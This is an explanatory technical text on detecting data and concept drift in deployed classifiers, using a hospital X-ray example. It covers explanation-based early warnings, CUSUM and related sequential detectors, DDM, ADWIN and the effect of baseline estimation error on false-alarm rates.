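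The calculation doesn't show whether the score still measures "drain". To check, the hospital has to run the labelled drain examples through the new model and, if the old vector no longer separates them, fit another. It could also look for a linear map from the new embeddings back to the old ones. Moayeri and colleagues found that such maps work surprisingly well even between vision models of different designs, in many cases explaining more than 60% of the variance, but a map can still lose a particular concept. Two versions of one classifier should usually be more alike than two different designs, but the hospital still needs the labelled examples to check whether the concept has been preserved.

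Greco and colleagues advise repeating the whole DriftLens preparation, with a new baseline and new thresholds, after the model is adapted. This is possible only if the hospital has stored the reference images themselves, because activations saved from the old model can't be converted exactly into the new model's.

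## When a warning can come before accuracy falls

The hospital wants its alarm to come before the classifier's errors rise. *Lead time* is the time between the alarm and the fall in performance. For one kind of drift, no monitor that works without labels can provide any lead time.

### Why unlabelled data can't reveal pure concept drift

Suppose the hospital adopts its new pneumonia guideline, and the images keep arriving from the same distribution as before. Let $T$ be whatever the monitor computes from the first $n$ images, such as their average brightness, the firing rate of a concept or a set of Shapley values. Because the model is frozen, $T$ is a fixed function of the images, so for any set $A$ of values

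$$P_{\text{old guideline}}(T\in A)=P_{\text{new guideline}}(T\in A).$$

The values that trigger an alarm form one such set, so an alarm under the new guideline is exactly as likely as a false alarm under the old one. This also holds for explanations of the model, because the new guideline changes the correct answer but not the prediction they explain.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, state this result for streams of images. They take two labelling rules that are equally likely in advance and produce the same distribution of images. A test looks at the images and names one of the rules. If it names the second rule with probability $a$, it does so with probability $a$ whichever rule is in force, and its chance of being wrong is

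$$\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12(1-a)=\tfrac12.$$

This is no better than tossing a coin, and more images don't help. The same applies to a sequential detector, where the average wait for an alarm after the change is the same as the average wait for a false alarm. For the daily chart with limits at three standard deviations, that is about 370 days.

The argument holds only if the distribution of the whole image stream stays the same. If the new guideline also changed which patients doctors sent for an X-ray, a monitor could detect that change in $P(X)$. If $P(X)$ stays the same, the information has to come from outside the images. Lamaakal and colleagues give their model a written description of the revised categories and a few examples labelled under the new rule.

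*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* gives an example of drift that input monitors miss. Its classifier uses a workplace survey to predict whether an employee has sought treatment for a mental-health condition. In the simulation, employees report as often as before that their condition interferes with work, but they increasingly treat it themselves. The link between that answer and seeking treatment weakens by half over 20 steps, and precision falls from 0.78 to 0.69. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the answer never gives a p-value below 0.24, and a monitor based on PCA never raises an alarm.

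Another monitor in the simulation did raise alerts, at 14 of the 21 steps. It computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, for each of the 22 inputs and raised an alert when the largest value crossed a threshold. But the simulation did not change the distribution of the inputs, so the monitor would presumably have raised alerts about as often with no drift at all.

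### The two-cue mechanism

A warning can come before accuracy falls if drift starts in the inputs and harms the model only later. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (Szandala and Raczkowski, 2026) describes one way this can happen. The model can recognise a class from either of two cues. When drift removes the first cue, the predictions depend on the second, and accuracy falls only when that is lost too. An explanation of the predictions changes earlier, when the first cue is lost.

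Suppose the pneumonia classifier can use either a shadow in the lung or a blurred outline of the heart. Its score is the larger of two strengths, 1 for the shadow and 0.9 for the outline, and both would be 0 in a healthy patient. The Shapley values are then 0.55 for the shadow and 0.45 for the outline. New image-processing software gradually smooths the shadows away. The score falls only from 1 to 0.9, so the classifier still reports pneumonia, but the shadow's Shapley value falls from 0.55 to 0 and the outline's doubles to 0.9. A monitor that tracks attributions therefore has a large change to detect while the error rate is still the same.

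This is consistent with the impossibility argument, because losing the shadows changes $P(X)$. A monitor that compares the images directly might therefore give the same warning.

If an alarm comes after the drift begins, its lead can't be longer than the time from the start of the drift to the fall in performance. If both cues vanish on the same day, that time is close to zero. If the model never learned to use the second cue, errors rise as soon as the first one vanishes.

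### An experiment on changing graphs

Szandala and Raczkowski tested the mechanism on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. Each synthetic graph had 25 nodes, and the classifier learned to recognise graphs that contained densely connected clusters. Most of the graphs with clusters had two, A and B. The other 35% had only B, so a model could learn to recognise graphs with clusters without using A.

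Each run was a stream of 130 batches of 64 graphs, one batch per step. The classifier trained on the first 22 steps, and the next 23 were used for calibration. In the gradual scenarios, drift eroded A between steps 55 and 79 and B between steps 91 and 115.

A second network, the explainer, gave each edge a weight for how much the classifier relied on it. The main signal, the mass channel, measures how much of this weight disappears from the kinds of edge that mattered most in the reference data. An edge's kind depends on how many neighbours its two ends have. Node numbers are a poor basis for comparison because nodes appear and disappear. When Szandala and Raczkowski shuffled the numbers without changing the graphs, a signal indexed by node number changed by 0.69, but the mass channel stayed the same. A Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of the CUSUM, turned each signal into an alarm.

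They measured harm by the coverage of a *conformal predictor*, which outputs a set of classes meant to include the true one at a chosen rate, here 90%. To build one, the hospital would take $n$ labelled images and give each the score $s=1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the true class. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest score. The set for a new image contains every class for which one minus the model's probability is at most $\hat q$.

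With 999 calibration images, $\hat q$ is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with a 90% probability of pneumonia gets only "pneumonia", and one with 60% gets both classes. As long as new and calibration images are exchangeable, the set contains the true class at least 90% of the time. Drift can break this guarantee, and Szandala and Raczkowski treated harm as starting at the step when coverage fell. Computing coverage requires labels, which they used for evaluation but not for the alarms.

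Coverage can fall well before accuracy does. The median $\hat q$ in the synthetic runs was 0.018, so a prediction set left out the true class whenever the model gave it a probability below about 98%. A correct prediction made with 95% confidence would then count as a coverage failure. Warning before coverage falls is therefore a stricter test of the monitor than warning before accuracy falls, but using coverage also means counting as harm some changes that a hospital acting only on the predicted class wouldn't notice.

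### Results in the six scenarios

Szandala and Raczkowski pre-registered the experiment by recording a prediction for each of six scenarios before the main runs. They added a control in which they expected harm without an alarm. Each scenario had 30 runs with separately trained models.

| Change in the graphs | Prediction | Median lead, mass channel (steps) | Runs with a positive lead | Median lead, two channels (steps) |
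|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's nodes disappear | Lead | +13 | 93% | +13 |
| A's edges thin out | Lead | +9 | 70% | +14.5 |
| A's nodes disappear and harmless edges appear | Lead | +8 | 70% | +8 |
| A's edges reroute through new nodes | Lead | −14 | 7% | +8.5 |
| A and B collapse together | No lead | −1 | 3% | 0 |
| Harmless edges appear | No alarm | No alarm in 30 runs | – | 1 alarm in 10 new runs |
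| Control: background edges become denser | Harm, no alarm | No alarm in 30 runs | – | Alarm in 29 of 30 runs |

Five of the six predictions held, but the leads varied widely. In the thinning scenario, the leads in the middle half of the runs ranged from −3 to +21 steps.

The prediction failed when A's edges rerouted through new nodes. The new edges were the same kind as the old ones, so the total weight on that kind hardly changed until after coverage had fallen. Szandala and Raczkowski then added a second channel, which compares the spread of weight across kinds of edge with its spread in the reference data. An alarm from either channel counts, and the median lead in this scenario became +8.5. They chose this repair after seeing the failure and describe it as a recovery, not a confirmed prediction.

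In the control, a denser background, which is ordinary input drift, made coverage fail in all 30 runs. The mass channel raised no alarm in any of them because it detects only lost weight, not extra edges elsewhere. The second channel raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 runs.

The mass channel doesn't measure only what the classifier relies on, because when an edge disappears, its weight is lost too. Szandala and Raczkowski also tried a version that divides the weight by the current number of edges of each kind, which largely removes this effect. When A's nodes disappeared, that version had a median lead of 6.5 steps instead of 13. So about half of the lead in this scenario seems to come from the loss of the edges themselves, which a monitor could measure without any explanation of the model.

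False alarms were counted by run. In the harmless scenario, the mass channel raised no alarms in 30 runs of 85 steps each, or 2,550 steps. If false alarms arrive at a constant rate, this result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average run length as short as about 850 steps. For the hospital, which processes one batch a day, that would mean a false alarm about every two years. The two-channel version had one false alarm in ten runs that weren't used to tune it, too few runs to estimate its false alarm rate precisely. In the harmful scenarios, no alarm came before the drift began, so none of the leads came from a chance false alarm.

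### Which models had a second cue

The 30 models differed by chance in how well they had learned to use B alone. Szandala and Raczkowski deleted cluster A from the reference graphs and measured each model's accuracy on what was left. Eighteen of the 30 reached the pre-registered threshold of 96%.

The eighteen had a median lead of 29 steps when A's nodes disappeared, 20.5 when its edges thinned and 14 in the mixed scenario. The twelve had a median of −3.5 steps, and fewer than half of their runs had any lead. This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the test came before the drift and the models all saw the same kind of data. In a further check, the explainer's weights shifted one or two steps after A stopped being useful, and accuracy fell within a step of when the last usable cue was lost.

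A hospital could run the same test before deployment by erasing the shadows from labelled X-rays and checking whether the classifier still recognised pneumonia, but it would have to guess which cue would fade.

The timing of the drop in coverage also fits this account. When A's nodes disappeared, coverage fell a median of 30 steps after the drift began, at about step 85, before the drift had started on B. In many runs, losing A alone evidently made the model less confident and lowered coverage.

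Szandala and Raczkowski also report a rank correlation of 0.79 between the lead and the time from the start of drift to the fall in coverage. Part of this correlation comes from how the two quantities are defined. Both end when coverage falls, so both tend to be longer in runs where it falls late.

Every scenario that removes A also removes B, so the experiment doesn't show how often harm would follow the loss of A if the loss of B weren't scheduled. An alarm after the loss of A shows only that the model has lost its spare cue. At the hospital, the software might smooth away the shadows while the outline of the heart never changes. The warning could still be useful, because a classifier with one cue left is more fragile.

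### Simpler signals led by as much

If the loss of A changes the inputs, a direct comparison of the graphs should also detect it. Szandala and Raczkowski compared the number of neighbours per node in each batch with the reference data. For a fair comparison, they set each signal's threshold to the lowest value that produced no alarm in the harmless scenario. Across the 150 harmful runs, the median lead was 8 steps for the neighbour counts and 3 for the mass channel. The neighbour counts also detected the denser background in every run. When A's edges were rerouted, the neighbour counts led by 22 steps, while the mass channel was 10 steps late. The model's average uncertainty about its predictions gave no lead at any threshold.

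The argument for using explanations therefore depends more on their specificity than on their speed. At the detector's default threshold, the neighbour counts raised an alarm in 87% of the harmless runs, though a higher threshold removed those alarms and kept the lead of 8 steps. Szandala and Raczkowski argue that the two kinds of signal complement each other, since an alarm from the explanation indicates a change in what the model relies on. The lead halved in the version where A's nodes disappeared, which suggests some caution about how specific the mass channel is.

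### Transaction networks and a real shutdown

They then used Elliptic, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions labelled licit or illicit. Each example was a transaction with its neighbours up to two links away. They drew examples at random from one pool, so the stream was stationary until they altered it in two stages. In the first, they removed the best-connected neighbour from more and more examples. In the second, they gave illicit transactions the features of licit ones, as fraudsters might to escape detection.

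The mass channel raised an alarm during the first stage in all 15 repetitions. The harm measure detected a rise in errors in 14 of them, a median of 27 steps after the alarm. On 15 unaltered streams, the mass channel raised no false alarms. Neighbour counts gave 32 steps of warning, with two false alarms in 15 streams, and a comparison of embeddings gave 30 steps, with three false alarms. These differences in false alarms could be due to chance.

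Szandala and Raczkowski chose when the second stage would begin, so the 27 steps depend on that choice. The result shows that the monitor reacts promptly to the removal of well-connected neighbours on realistic data. But that removal doesn't cause fraudsters to start imitating honest users, and the experiment can't establish that it usually happens first.

They had planned to measure harm by coverage here too, but used the error rate instead because the threshold $\hat q$ for the illicit class came out at 0.99 or higher in 14 of 15 repetitions. With a threshold that high, the prediction sets almost never excluded the illicit class, so its coverage couldn't fall however poor the predictions became.

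Elliptic also contains one real event, the closure of a darknet market at the 43rd time step. The monitor ran from step 26, but none of the label-free signals gave a warning before the closure or an alarm when it happened. With one threshold for both classes, coverage of illicit transactions fell to 8% after the closure. Overall coverage rose to 93% because only about a tenth of the labelled transactions were illicit, and the prediction sets for the rest usually contained the true label.

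Szandala and Raczkowski attribute the miss to the suddenness of the closure, which left the model no time to fall back on a second cue. But with a separate threshold for each class, coverage of illicit transactions collapsed in 14 of 15 repetitions, a median of three steps before the closure, so some of the deterioration had begun earlier, and the signals missed that too. The 15 repetitions all replay the same history, so the evidence on naturally occurring harm comes from a single event, which the signals gave no warning of. The batches in this test also had a fixed share of each class, which a deployed monitor could arrange only with labels.

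### The Prediction Uncertainty Index

*Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signal that can change while the error rate stays the same. For each example, the signal is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true class. If this probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 for patients with pneumonia, the classifier still classifies them correctly, but the signal rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

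The index requires the true class, so the hospital could compute it only when the labels arrived, weeks after the X-ray, at the same time as the error rate. Its warning is early only compared with an error count based on the same labels. Because it uses labels, the index can detect pure concept drift, which no label-free signal can.

Lu and colleagues prove that if the histogram of the index is identical in two windows of data, the error rates are identical too. Their histogram puts all misclassified examples in one bin, so the share in that bin is the error rate. The converse fails, because the model can become less sure of its correct answers without making more errors. They conclude that the index is at least as sensitive as the error rate, but a proof about identical histograms does not establish this for limited samples. A test spread over many bins may need more data than a test of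 the error rate alone to detect a given rise in errors.

Their detector splits the recent stream in two at every possible point, applies a chi-squared test to each split, and raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below a threshold. They tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001. They state that the threshold applies to each comparison separately, and they do not correct for the number of comparisons. The chance of a false alarm therefore rises as the stream grows, as it does with the hospital's evening test.

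The main experiments retrained a classifier after each alarm and measured its accuracy. When the classifiers also learned continuously, one of the three versions of the new detector came first in 17 of 24 comparisons with seven older detectors. This suggests that the alarms came at useful times for retraining. But the experiments did not measure false alarms or the time from an alarm to a performance drop, and a needless alarm has little effect on the results of such a test if retraining on recent data does no harm.

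### Eight years of product reviews

Bruin (2025) reports a much longer lead in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, a Delft University of Technology thesis that compares embedding distances. Bruin trained a recommendation model on early Amazon fashion reviews and replayed later ones in order of date. The deployment was simulated with a public set of about 110,000 reviews, although the abstract calls it a deployed system.

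Bruin compared two kinds of drift measure on the model's embeddings. Vector metrics, such as Euclidean distance, measure how far new embeddings lie from a running baseline. Distribution metrics, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compare whole histograms. Vector metrics crossed a warning threshold of 0.25 on average 87 days before the model's AUROC began to fall, with a stated margin of 12 days. Distribution metrics crossed it 34 days after the fall began, with a margin of 15 days.

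The averages cover "all performance degradation events", but Bruin doesn't state how many there were. The results describe one long decline. AUROC stayed near 0.99 until 2020, began to fall in spring 2021, and reached 0.58 by mid-2022 without recovering. If this was the only decline, the averages may reflect differences between metrics more than repeated success at prediction. The figures for 2021 also conflict. In the text, AUROC falls to 0.65 by the end of the year, while a table gives an average of 0.960 with a spread of only 0.012.

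A long lead is weak evidence without a count of false alarms. The daily chart with an average run length of 370 days will probably raise a false alarm in its first year. If a decline began at the end of that year, the first such alarm would count as a "lead" of about 210 days on average. The vector metrics did better in one respect, since their combined scores stayed at or below 0.10 from 2015 to mid-2020. But Bruin also describes them as prone to false positives, reports that only some were stable before the decline, and does not count how often the others crossed the threshold.

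## Accumulating evidence when the expected change is known

The CUSUM carries evidence over from one day to the next, unlike the hospital's evening test. Its original form requires two distributions in advance, $f$, which the monitored number follows while nothing is wrong, and $g$, which it would follow after the change. The hospital can estimate $f$ from reference data. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, suggest choosing $g$ to represent either a particular fault or the smallest change worth detecting.

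### Deriving the CUSUM

The likelihood ratio $g(X_i)/f(X_i)$ measures how much better $g$ explains an observation than $f$ does. Its logarithm is positive when the observation favours a change and negative when it favours no change, and the logarithms of independent observations add up. If the change came at observation $k$, the evidence for it by observation $n$ is the sum of the logarithms from $k$ to $n$. The hospital doesn't know $k$, so the CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum:

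$$W_n=\max_{1\le k\le n+1}\;\sum_{i=k}^{n}\log\frac{g(X_i)}{f(X_i)}.$$

The choice $k=n+1$ means that no change has happened yet, and its sum is zero. A new observation adds the same term to every existing sum, so the largest one stays the largest unless it falls below zero. The monitor therefore needs to store only one number:

$$W_n=\max\left(0,\;W_{n-1}+\log\frac{g(X_n)}{f(X_n)}\right),\qquad W_0=0.$$

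It raises an alarm when $W_n$ first reaches a threshold $h$.

Suppose the daily number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the hospital wants to detect a rise in its mean from 0 to 1. The logarithm is then $X_n-0.5$. The 0.5 that the chart subtracts at each step is the *allowance*, usually written $k$, and it is half the shift the hospital wants to detect. If five days give 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, −0.3 and 1.8, the CUSUM takes the values 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5 and 1.8.

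The reset at zero matters because the sum falls while nothing is wrong, here by 0.5 a day on average. Without the reset, 200 normal days would take it to about −100. After a shift it would rise by 0.5 a day on average and need about 200 more days just to get back to zero.

### False alarms and delay

While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio has an expected value of exactly 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_f\left[\frac{g(X)}{f(X)}\right]=\int g(x)\,dx=1.$$

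The running product of these ratios behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game. His chance of ever holding $e^h$ pounds is at most $e^{-h}$, since otherwise he would have more than £1 on average. Each reset of the CUSUM starts a new game, and the alarm is raised when the gambler's money reaches $e^h$ pounds in one of them. On average this takes at least $e^h$ games, and each game lasts at least one observation, so the average run length is at least $e^h$ observations.

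Lorden proved a more general version, which is described in *Beyond boundaries*. For any test with at most a probability $\alpha$ of ever raising a false alarm, starting a new copy at every observation and stopping at the first alarm from any copy gives an ARL of at least $1/\alpha$. E-detectors extend this idea to unknown distributions.

After the change, each observation adds on average

$$D(g\,\|\,f)=\mathbb{E}_g\left[\log\frac{g(X)}{f(X)}\right]=\int g(x)\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,dx.$$

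This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of $g$ from $f$, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A total that rises by $D$ per observation takes about $h/D$ observations to reach $h$. The expected delay is longest when the change occurs while $W$ is zero, because a positive total is already closer to $h$.

Raising the threshold is therefore cheap. Adding 2.3 to $h$ multiplies the guaranteed ARL by ten but lengthens the delay by only $2.3/D$ observations.

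### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Lorden proved that, under his definition of worst-case delay, the smallest delay possible for a detector with an ARL of at least $\gamma$ is about $\log\gamma/D$ when $\gamma$ is large. A CUSUM with $h=\log\gamma$ achieves this asymptotically, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer.

In 1986 Moustakides proved that the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay for every $\gamma\ge1$, if its threshold makes the ARL exactly $\gamma$. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) restates the problem he solved and relies on a different proof, which Ritov published in 1990.

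Both theorems assume independent observations, an abrupt change from $f$ to $g$, and exact knowledge of both distributions. Wang and Xie note that Lai extended the asymptotic result in 1998 to some kinds of dependent data, in which the average log-likelihood ratio converges to a constant. None of these results applies to a change to a distribution other than $g$.

The theorems also depend on how early alarms are penalized. Cooper and Meyn (2024), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, give the example of a car engine that makes a noise, loses power and seizes an hour later. An alarm shortly before the engine seizes is formally false, but the driver would still want it. They penalize an early alarm in proportion to how early it is. With this penalty, the approximately best increment is the log-likelihood ratio plus a small constant, which is about 0.01 if the change has a 1%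 chance of occurring each day.

### Fourteen observations or 855

Setting $h=\ln 1000\approx6.9$ guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 observations. If the mean of a normal variable rises by one standard deviation, the divergence is $\tfrac12$, so the delay is about $6.9/0.5\approx14$ observations.

Now suppose the hospital monitors whether each prediction is wrong, and wants to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%. Each error adds $\ln(0.08/0.05)=0.470$ to the CUSUM, and each correct prediction subtracts 0.032. The divergence is

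$$0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.05}+0.92\ln\frac{0.92}{0.95}\approx0.0081,$$

and the delay is about $6.9/0.0081\approx855$ labelled predictions. It is so long because a single outcome contains little information. The three-point rise is only 0.14 of the standard deviation of one right-or-wrong result.

These delays are approximate. Accounting for the reset and for how far the total overshoots the threshold leaves the first at 14 and shortens the second to about 750. The actual ARL is also far longer than the guaranteed 1,000 observations. It is about 6,400 for the mean shift and 170,000 for the error rate, and the latter is about a year and a half at 300 labelled predictions a day. Lowering the threshold to 4.1 would roughly halve the error-rate delay, but the hospital would then get a false alarm about once a month.

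With 300 labels a day, 855 predictions take only three days to label, so the wait for labels is the bigger problem. If labels arrive three weeks late, the alarm comes about 24 days after the change, when the classifier has already made about 216 extra errors. If staff can also confirm only 20 diagnoses a day, the alarm takes about 64 days, and the classifier makes about 575 extra errors. Rare classes slow detection further. With the same threshold, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of pneumonia cases missed takes about 245 confirmed cases, which take 16 days to accumulate if 5% of 300 daily patients have pneumonia.

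An error monitor can confirm harm but rarely gives an early warning. A label-free signal that shifts by one standard deviation per image would raise an alarm after about 14 images, on the same day, but couldn't confirm harm.

The CUSUM also detects a shift of one standard deviation faster than the daily chart with limits at three standard deviations. The daily chart takes 44 days, while a pair of CUSUMs, one for rises and one for falls, takes about 10 with $k=0.5$ and a combined ARL equal to the chart's. The daily chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, since one day is often enough to detect it.

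### A trial on mammograms

In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues tested a two-sided CUSUM on a cancer classifier. They monitored its specificity, the share of cancer-free exams it correctly clears, using 100 exams a day. After 60 days they began filtering noise out of the images, and mean specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random selections of exams.

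With $k=0.5$ and $h=4$, both in standard deviations of the daily figure, the CUSUM detected the change after 3.1 days on average and gave a false alarm about every 285 days. Raising $h$ to 5 lengthened the delay to 4.1 days and the time between false alarms to 990 days. With $k=1$ and $h=4$, the delay was 7.1 days and the time between false alarms was 14,979 days. The last estimate must be based on about four false alarms, because the 1,000 runs contained at most 60,000 days before the change.

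This alarm was for an improvement in specificity. Because the test used only cancer-free exams, it couldn't show whether the filter also made the classifier miss more cancers.

### Shiryaev–Roberts and EWMA

The *Shiryaev–Roberts* procedure adds up the evidence for all possible starting points, whereas the CUSUM uses only the best one. Its update rule is

$$R_n=(1+R_{n-1})\,\frac{g(X_n)}{f(X_n)},\qquad R_0=0,$$

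and it raises an alarm when $R_n$ reaches a threshold $A$, which guarantees an ARL of at least $A$. Suppose three observations have likelihood ratios of 2, 0.5 and 4. Starting from the first, second and third observation, the products are 4, 2 and 4. Shiryaev–Roberts gives their sum, 10, and the CUSUM gives the logarithm of the largest, $\ln 4$.

Wang and Xie report that Shiryaev–Roberts is exactly optimal for a different measure of delay, the sum of the delays over all possible change times. This measure suits a monitor that has run for a long time and restarted after several false alarms. Both procedures need the same knowledge of $f$ and $g$.

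An *exponentially weighted moving average* (EWMA) doesn't use $g$ at all. It gives less weight to older observations:

$$Z_n=(1-\lambda)Z_{n-1}+\lambda X_n,\qquad Z_0=\mu_0,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the normal mean. It raises an alarm when $Z_n>\mu_0+L\sigma_Z$, where $\sigma_Z$ is the standard deviation of $Z_n$ and soon settles at $\sigma\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the last ten observations have 89% of the weight.

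Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, applied this to a classifier's errors. They estimated the normal error rate from the whole stream so far and adjusted $L$ as the estimate changed, to keep the ARL constant. They found that the same settings gave a competing detector different ARLs on different datasets, such as 600 on one artificial stream and 285 on another.

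In most of their artificial tests, the two classes swapped labels abruptly, which causes a much larger increase in errors than a rise from 5% to 8%. With $\lambda=0.2$ and an error rate of 5%, the chart's standard deviation $\sigma_Z$ is 0.073, so a rise of three percentage points is less than half a standard deviation. A hospital trying to detect that rise would need a much smaller $\lambda$.

Their formulas for $L$ also need checking before use. At an error rate of 5%, the formulas give limits of 2.45 for an ARL of 100, 3.65 for 400 and 1.55 for 1,000, although a longer ARL requires a higher limit. With a limit of 1.55, every misclassification would raise an alarm, which means about one alarm per 20 predictions.

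### Page–Hinkley, DDM and ADWIN

The remaining methods estimate the baseline from the stream itself. *Page–Hinkley* is a CUSUM in which the running mean $\bar X_i$ of all observations so far replaces the known baseline:

$$m_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(X_i-\bar X_i-k),\qquad\text{alarm when } m_n-\min_{i\le n}m_i>h.$$

Subtracting the minimum has the same effect as resetting at zero. The method becomes less sensitive after a change because the running mean moves towards the new level. If the mean rises by one standard deviation after 20 normal days and $k=0.5$, the total climbs on average by only 3.6 over the next 20 days and then starts to fall, so it would often fail to reach a threshold of 6.9. After 200 normal days, the same shift would take the total to 6.9 in about 15 days.

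The *Drift Detection Method* (DDM) tracks the error rate $p_i$ since the last reset and its standard deviation $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point where $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. The documentation page scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift detection.DDM* gives two levels:

$$p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min}\ \text{(warning)},\qquad p_i+s_i\ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}\ \text{(alarm)}.$$

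DDM is based on the idea that a learner's error rate should fall as it sees more examples from a stationary distribution, according to R Documentation's *Adapted Drift Detection Method (DDM) method*. By default, it waits for 30 examples before testing. But a classifier with a 5% error rate has a 21% chance of getting its first 30 right. If it does, both stored values are zero, and the next mistake is enough to raise an alarm.

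DDM gives every past prediction equal weight, so the longer it runs, the more slowly it detects a change. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8% after 1,000 predictions, and errors then arrive at exactly the expected rate, DDM takes about 1,000 more predictions to raise an alarm. If the rise comes after 10,000 predictions, it takes about 1,700 more, and if it comes after 100,000, about 4,900. In *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, Rodrigues, Sebastião and Gama conclude from experiments on error streams that fast detection requires discarding old data or giving it less weight.

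*ADWIN* discards old data only when they disagree with recent data. It keeps a window of $n$ values between 0 and 1, and considers splits of that window into an older part of $n_0$ values and a newer part of $n_1$. It raises an alarm if, for any split, the two averages differ by at least

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},\qquad \frac1m=\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1},$$

where $\delta$ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. It then drops the oldest values until no split exceeds the limit. The window therefore grows while the stream is stable and shrinks after a change.

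ADWIN needs neither $f$ nor $g$, but it takes longer to detect a change. Suppose the window holds 100,000 predictions with a 5% error rate, and $\delta=0.01$. ADWIN then needs about 11,000 more labelled predictions to detect a rise to 8%. A version that also estimates the variance of the errors needs about 2,700, still three times as many as the CUSUM. *Learning with Online Drift Detection* presents a related method that tests a single split point and so needs only a fixed number of counters.

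### When the assumed change is wrong

Cooper and Meyn analyse a CUSUM whose increment is some function $F(X)$ other than the true log-likelihood ratio. It needs a negative average increment before the change and a positive one after it. The delay is then about $h/m_1$, where $m_1$ is the average increment after the change. For independent data and rare changes, the ARL grows roughly as $e^{vh}$, where $v$ is the positive solution of

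$$\mathbb{E}_f\left[e^{vF(X)}\right]=1.$$

The true log-likelihood ratio gives $v=1$.

For the chart with allowance $k$, the average increment after a shift of size $s$ is $s-k$. If the real shift is smaller than $k$, the total still tends to fall after the change, and only random variation can cause an alarm. In a simulation, Prathapan and colleagues lowered the mean of a performance measure by 0.6 standard deviations and used $k=1$, which is right for a shift of 2 standard deviations. With $h=4$, the CUSUM took 184 days on average to detect the change. A chart designed for the real shift, with $k=0.3$ and about the same ARL, would need about 38 days.

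A smaller mismatch adds less delay. With $k=0.6$, twice the best value, the average delay was 26.5 days, while a matched chart with a similar ARL would take about 21. The hospital should therefore choose $g$ to represent the smallest shift that matters. The chart will still detect a larger shift quickly, though slightly later than a chart designed for it.

### When the baseline is wrong

A wrong $g$ lengthens the delay but doesn't affect the guaranteed ARL, because the gambler's argument depends only on $f$. An error in the baseline, however, can make the ARL much shorter than the guarantee. If the hospital's estimate of the normal mean is too low by 0.1, every increment is too high by 0.1, and the chart behaves as if its allowance were 0.4 instead of 0.5. The table shows the effect on the upward CUSUM with $k=0.5$ and $h=6.9$, calculated with a standard approximation for normal data.

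| Error in the estimated mean (standard deviations) | As a share of $k$ | ARL (days) | Delay after a shift of 1 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 too low | half | 410 | 10 |
| 0.1 too low | a fifth | 2,000 | 12 |
| None | – | 6,400 | 14 |
| 0.1 too high | a fifth | 22,000 | 17 |
| 0.25 too high | half | 160,000 | 24 |

A baseline estimate that is too low by the whole allowance reduces the average run length to about 65 days. In a two-sided chart, an error in either direction causes extra false alarms, because a low estimate triggers the CUSUM for increases and a high estimate triggers the CUSUM for decreases.

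Errors of this size are common, because the mean of $m$ independent reference days has a standard error of $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.1 for 100 days and 0.2 for 25. The ARL has a 5% chance of being below about 970 days with 100 reference days, and below about 200 days with 25. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) simulates the same problem for a related chart with 25, 50 and 100 reference groups, and recommends at least 100 when the ARL has to meet a firm requirement.

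The ARL averaged over possible reference samples can hide the problem. In the table, the ARLs for errors of 0.1 in the two directions average 12,000 days, nearly twice the intended figure, yet one of them is less than a third of the intended figure. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even where the ARL increases. It suggests setting a minimum ARL and limiting the share of possible reference samples that would produce a chart below that minimum. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) has a similar aim. It resamples the reference data to see how much the estimates could vary, then adjusts the threshold to match.

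Adding more reference days reduces only the random error in the baseline. An exact yearly average can still be 0.25 too low as a baseline every January, and the chart then behaves all month as in the first row of the table. A periodic CUSUM uses a different baseline for each part of the cycle, and a risk-adjusted CUSUM uses a different one for each patient.

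## Detecting change when the distributions are unknown

A CUSUM requires formulas for the data's distribution before and after a change. A hospital that monitors 768-dimensional image embeddings has neither formula and may not know what kind of change to expect. But it has reference data, which it can compare directly with a window of recent images.

### Three ways to compare two samples

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* works on one number per image, such as brightness. Let $\hat F(x)$ be the share of reference images with a value of at most $x$, and $\hat G(x)$ the same share among recent images. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

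$$D=\max_x\left|\hat F(x)-\hat G(x)\right|.$$

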